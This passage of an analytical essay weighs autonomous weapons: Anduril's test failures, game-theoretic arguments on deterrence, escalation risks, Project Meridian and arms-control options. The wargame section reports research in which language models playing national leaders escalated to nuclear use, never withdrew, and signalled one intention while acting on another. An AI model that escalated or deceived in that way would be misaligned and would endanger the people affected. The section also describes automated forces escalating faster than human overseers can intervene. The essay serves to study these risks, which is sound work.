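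Little of the testing is public. The extended-range tower passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024, but neither CBP nor Anduril appears to have published what the test measured or how often the tower was wrong. Anduril later added engineers to the team refining its long-range detection, according to a company release carried by Unmanned Airspace. The company has also claimed that Lattice recognizes threats more accurately than human operators do. Heller's test for autonomous weapons requires exactly this comparison, but Popular Science quoted the claim from marketing material, without figures.

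There is also little evidence that the towers achieve their purpose. In 2017, before Anduril's towers arrived, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that CBP could not yet fully measure what its surveillance technology contributed. Dave Maass of EFF told Reason in 2026 that studies had never shown that surveillance towers work. CBP says it evaluates the technology on detection, agents' response and safety, and mission outcomes. It could at least partly answer Asaro by publishing the results.

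### Weapons in tests and in Ukraine

Most public information about how Anduril's weapons perform comes from press reports of failures. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account in November 2025. In a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Lattice failed to carry out commands and sat idle in the water, and sailors warned of a possible loss of life. That summer, a ground test damaged the engine of an uncrewed Fury aircraft. In August, a test of Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Also in November, Reuters reported that two Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet.

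The Journal reported that soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets.

Anduril answered that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the incidents did not point to fundamental flaws. This is a reasonable reply about tests, because engineers test prototypes to find out how they break, and a company that never crashed anything would probably be testing too gently. Fury first flew that October, a few months after the engine damage, and has since gone into production. The reports also give the number of failures but not the number of trials, so they don't show whether the failure rate was unusually high.

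The answer is less convincing for Ukraine, where soldiers relied on Altius drones in a war and then gave up on them. Russian jamming has defeated many Western drones that did well on test ranges, so Anduril's record there may not be unusual, but it is the closest Altius has come to a public independent trial.

The Army has been more patient with Lattice. Reuters reported that an internal memo in September 2025 rated an early version of the Army's new battlefield command network, which Anduril was building with several partners, as "very high risk" because of weak security. The Army said it was fixing the problems. In October 2026 it gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network, which runs on Lattice, to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The award suggests the Army is satisfied enough to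 continue, but it is weak evidence of how the network will perform in a war.

These failures matter to Stephens's argument because he defends the weapons partly on their precision, and a drone that misses its target is not precise. They provide much less evidence about whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian. The reports describe boats that stopped, an engine that broke and drones that crashed. None describes a weapon that had no malfunction but targeted the wrong person, which is the failure Human Rights Watch fears most.

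Crashes and misses are also easier to notice than strikes on the wrong target. The Ukrainian soldiers could stop using Altius because they saw it crash. If a drone reliably hit trucks but sometimes picked civilian ones, its operator might see a successful strike on the screen each time and learn of the mistake only if someone inspected the wreck.

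## Whether building AI weapons first deters war or speeds it up

A weapon that always hit the right target could still make war more likely, if owning it made a government readier to fight or made its rival afraid to wait. Stephens thinks AI weapons in large numbers would help to keep the peace. He has not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. China and other rivals will build these weapons whatever the United States does.
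2. A government that is thinking of attacking weighs what it could gain against what it expects to lose.
3. Thousands of cheap autonomous weapons, and factories that can replace them, raise the expected losses.
4. So the United States makes an attack less likely by building them first and in quantity.

The second premise is standard deterrence theory, and the third is plausible after a war in which American forces used up years of missile production in weeks. The first is more doubtful because it assumes the rival's choice is fixed, when the rival may be building AI weapons partly because America is. The conclusion also applies only to wars that someone starts deliberately, since deterrence does little to prevent a war that begins by mistake.

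Stephens's colleague Christian Brose adds that there is no time to wait. In *Our military is built for the wrong century*, an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he said Americans tend to think the future of war is ten years away when much of it has already arrived. Stephens does not see weapons as the only way to constrain China. When Arena asked whether missiles aimed at shipping straits could do it, he answered that "trade is the only real lever we have". He may have meant pressure short of war, and he expects China to reduce its dependence on trade, which would make weapons more important.

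### Build or restrain

A simple game shows what the argument depends on. Two states each choose whether to build AI weapons or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative, with the American payoff listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better by one point either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both build and get 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, Stephens is right that holding back alone is a mistake, but both sides would be better off with an agreement to hold back, which would give them 3 each.

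If the weapons are prone to accidents, a state that builds alone risks stumbling into a war it did not want, so its payoff might fall from 4 to 2.5. Each state then does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by building. If the rival builds, it gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on what each state believes about the other.

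Whether a state does better by holding back depends on *p*, the probability that its rival restrains. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. That threshold changes with the payoffs. If being the only one without the weapons is a disaster, worth 0 instead of 1, *p* must be above 80 percent. If that payoff stays at 1 but accidents make the race worse, so that both sides building is worth 1.5 each, *p* only has to be above 50 percent.

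Much of the disagreement between Stephens and his critics is about these numbers, since he emphasizes the danger of falling behind and they emphasize the danger of the race itself. Neither side can do much about trust, which is especially hard to establish for this kind of weapon. Satellites can photograph missile factories, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which an update could change overnight without any visible sign.

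### How automated forces could start or widen a war

Critics most often warn about speed. For example, two navies might have armed drones patrolling the same strait. If one drone swerved to avoid a fishing boat, the other side's software could classify the turn as an attack and fire, and the first side's drones could fire back. All this could take a few seconds, which would leave a supervising officer too little time to use their authority to stop it.

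Something like this happened in finance on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent. Most of the loss reversed within half an hour, and exchanges now pause trading when prices move too fast. No similar authority can pause fighting between two armies, and deaths can't be reversed as most of the price losses were.

Automated systems may also misread signals. Governments in a crisis often try to show restraint by firing a warning shot or stopping short of a line. Software trained to detect threats might register only a missed shot and a ship within range. The usual example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screens reported five American missiles in September 1983. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that the sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, and that Petrov realized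 a real attack would almost certainly be much larger. A programmer could have written that rule into the software, but only by anticipating the problem. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that human control over warfare is "absolutely essential".

This fear is probably less urgent for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon be out of office, and that autocrats are even less willing to hand over such power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch. These restraints don't apply to drone patrols, and the more likely danger is a small clash between machines that leaves human leaders with a real war to manage.

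William Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, argued during the 2024 election campaign that robotic weapons would make it easier to go to war because the attacker would expect fewer casualties. A president has less reason to hesitate when the expected losses are drones rather than soldiers whose deaths must be explained to voters. Hartung made his argument in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, which responded to two other advocates of military AI, not Stephens, though it also criticized Anduril.

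But fewer deaths can also make it easier to hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment and said killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have been under far more pressure to go ahead.

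The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested both ideas in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by running the same crises with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. His players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, but they retaliated less harshly when they lost one. Autonomous weapons might therefore bring more small clashes and fewer large ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often small clashes escalate, which again raises the question of speed. The restraint also depends on the target, because an autonomous strike that kills the other side's soldiers gives its leaders as much reason to retaliate as a strike by a pilot would.

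### Wargames and simulated crises

The best-known experiment on the subject is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that works largely for the US government. The game simulated a future confrontation among the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and players could choose how much freedom to give them. Some players let their systems act more independently to show resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

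RAND's researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which would weaken Stephens's argument that AI weapons deter war. A state shows more willingness to fight for a place by risking its own soldiers there than by sending drones. However, players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with machines as a weaker commitment to allies. These findings come from one game, whose designers had to guess how the machines would behave. The game shows that experts can imagine a path to accidental escalation, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

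Autonomy might also strengthen a threat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less control over them. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if nobody can lose their nerve and cancel it. But the same lack of control, which critics fear, also means that nobody can cancel the retaliation after a false alarm.

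Most recent experiments put language models in the place of national leaders. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave five of them fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that the models tended to escalate, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. They included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

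Human leaders escalate too, so it is more useful to compare AI models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often made the same choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* goes further and describes AI systems in wargames simply as more "trigger-happy" than humans.

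Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers across 21 games. In each turn a model could signal one intention and then act on another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. Threats led to a stronger response more often than to compliance, and the conflict tended to speed up when both sides had credible reputations.

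That last result is the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about Stephens's argument. The models had nothing at stake, chose from an escalation ladder that Payne had designed, and may have treated the crisis as the kind of fiction that always ends in a nuclear launch. The sample was also small, with 21 games among three models, and the companies that made those models have since released stronger ones.

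Above all, these models differ from the software in Anduril's weapons, such as the Bolt-M, which tracks an object in a picture and does not bargain with a foreign leader. The simulations are better evidence about AI that advises governments. *Promise or Peril?* (McCauley, 2026) examines how such AI may affect leaders' decisions to go to war. However, the two uses are moving closer together. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a $100 million program in which OpenAI takes part but limits its role to the voice controls.

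### Investors and Project Meridian

Another objection concerns the financial interests of those making the argument. Hartung wrote that the chance to make "huge amounts of money" by moving quickly clouds decisions about AI weapons. Venture capital firms had put tens of billions of dollars into defense startups, and companies had hired dozens of former officials to make their case in Washington. He named Luckey among the donors to Trump and other Republicans. He added that once people accept the idea of a race with China, they stop discussing safeguards and negotiated limits.

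He did not name Stephens, but the point applies fairly strongly to him. Anduril's valuation makes sense only if governments buy far more of its weapons, so Stephens, as its chairman and an investor, gains if Washington believes his first premise. That is a reason to give little weight to his word alone and to ask for evidence that others can check. The premise may still be true, and people often invest in causes they believe in.

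The dispute became more concrete on September 30, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Luckey, Elon Musk and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, noted that Luckey's and Musk's companies both hold large Pentagon contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who oversees the study, said in December 2025 that he wanted to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs". Stephens has not been announced as one of its leaders, but he too would benefit if it recommended buying more autonomous weapons.

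On November 2, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington and Public Citizen, three watchdog groups, sued. They argue that Meridian is a federal advisory committee, which by law must have a charter, open meetings and a fair balance of members. POGO's *Complaint* (2026) says that Meridian had already met at least twice behind closed doors and that there are "no countervailing voices" on the risks of relying on AI in war. Stephens once sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which operates under the same law, so the law clearly allows advice from industry.

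The Pentagon's defense is that outside experts do not write the conclusions. NPR's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) asked about the conflict of interest. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a spokesperson replied that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, is responsible for the analysis and applies conflict-of-interest safeguards. The department did not say whether Luckey and Musk are government employees or contractors, and Anduril did not answer NPR's questions.

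MITRE's role is a safeguard if its analysts can reject what the leaders want. But Hegseth chose those leaders publicly and credited them in advance, which would make rejection uncomfortable. Scott Amey, a lawyer at POGO, also disputes the Pentagon's description of the work. He said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was presenting it as "some kind of contractor-like service", which is not how the founding memo describes it. The findings are due on January 28, 2027, and readers can judge at least the public version by whether it considers arms control or cheaper alternatives.

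In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin work by October 2027 and have its own power to buy weapons. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse (*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, 2026) that the command's purpose was to remove oversight that autonomous systems "so desperately need". Hegseth also suggested testing weapons on battlefields where feasible. Battlefield testing would produce better evidence than testing on a range in Oregon, as the Altius drones in Ukraine showed, but it would put people near the target at risk.

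In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) warned that "responsible AI" can become a label that stretches to cover whatever is legal. She thinks debates about rules and safeguards can miss the larger question of whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future. Stephens could accept that question, since his case for deterrence is an answer to it. But Schwarz is right that a company can pass every legal review without having to answer it.

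### Who may limit a weapon's use

A supplier can also refuse to allow some uses of its technology. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of roughly $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic was the first of the four cleared for classified work, according to WBUR (2026). Early in 2026 Anthropic said it would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted models without such restrictions and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Wright (2026) reported in *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'* that an appeals court upheld the label around the end of September, though the wider legal fight continues.

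Stephens, who blamed both sides, told Arena that a White House policy document on the Pentagon's relations with AI companies was a sign that those relations were being repaired. His broader principle, that elected governments should decide how to use weapons, seems to favor the Pentagon. But a company can decline to sell something without deciding whether the country goes to war. The government could buy from several of Anthropic's competitors instead.

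For the same reason, one AI company's refusal achieves little by itself. AI companies are in much the same position as the two states in the game, where a state that holds back alone loses to its rival. A law binding every supplier would change this, and it would come from the elected government that Stephens says should decide.

The defense journalist Sharon Weinberger raised a different concern with Wright, that new defense companies, unlike the old contractors, control how customers use their products. The Air Force never needed Lockheed Martin's permission to fly an F-22 on a bombing raid. Anduril has not claimed a right to veto how its weapons are used, but it owns the software they run on, and a government that depended on its updates would have to trust the company not to exercise such a veto.

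### Treaties, legislation and public opinion

If mutual restraint needs trust, governments could try to build that trust through a treaty. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee to support progress on the issue. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

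States that want a ban could negotiate a separate treaty without the states that oppose one, as happened with antipersonnel mines. Such a treaty might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not solve the game above, because the states most likely to fight each other with AI weapons would not be part of it.

The United States and China reached their one small agreement on military AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make if leaders never wanted to give up that control, and it does not cover conventional drones.

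A proposed American law, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would bind only the United States. Reported polling puts public support for it at 75 percent, but answers on this subject depend heavily on what people hear first. In a 2016 survey experiment, Horowitz found that Americans became more favorable to autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops. The majority for human control could therefore shrink if opponents brought up China during a campaign.

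Governments might do better to start by regulating conduct they can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, such as a ban on simulated attacks, and neither had to inspect the other's ships. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement might keep armed drones a set distance from the other side's forces, or require a way to signal that a machine has malfunctioned. Stephens could support this without giving up deterrence, because it would restrict how the weapons behave near each other without limiting how many Anduril can sell. For the same reason, it would not address the objection to machines choosing whom to kill.
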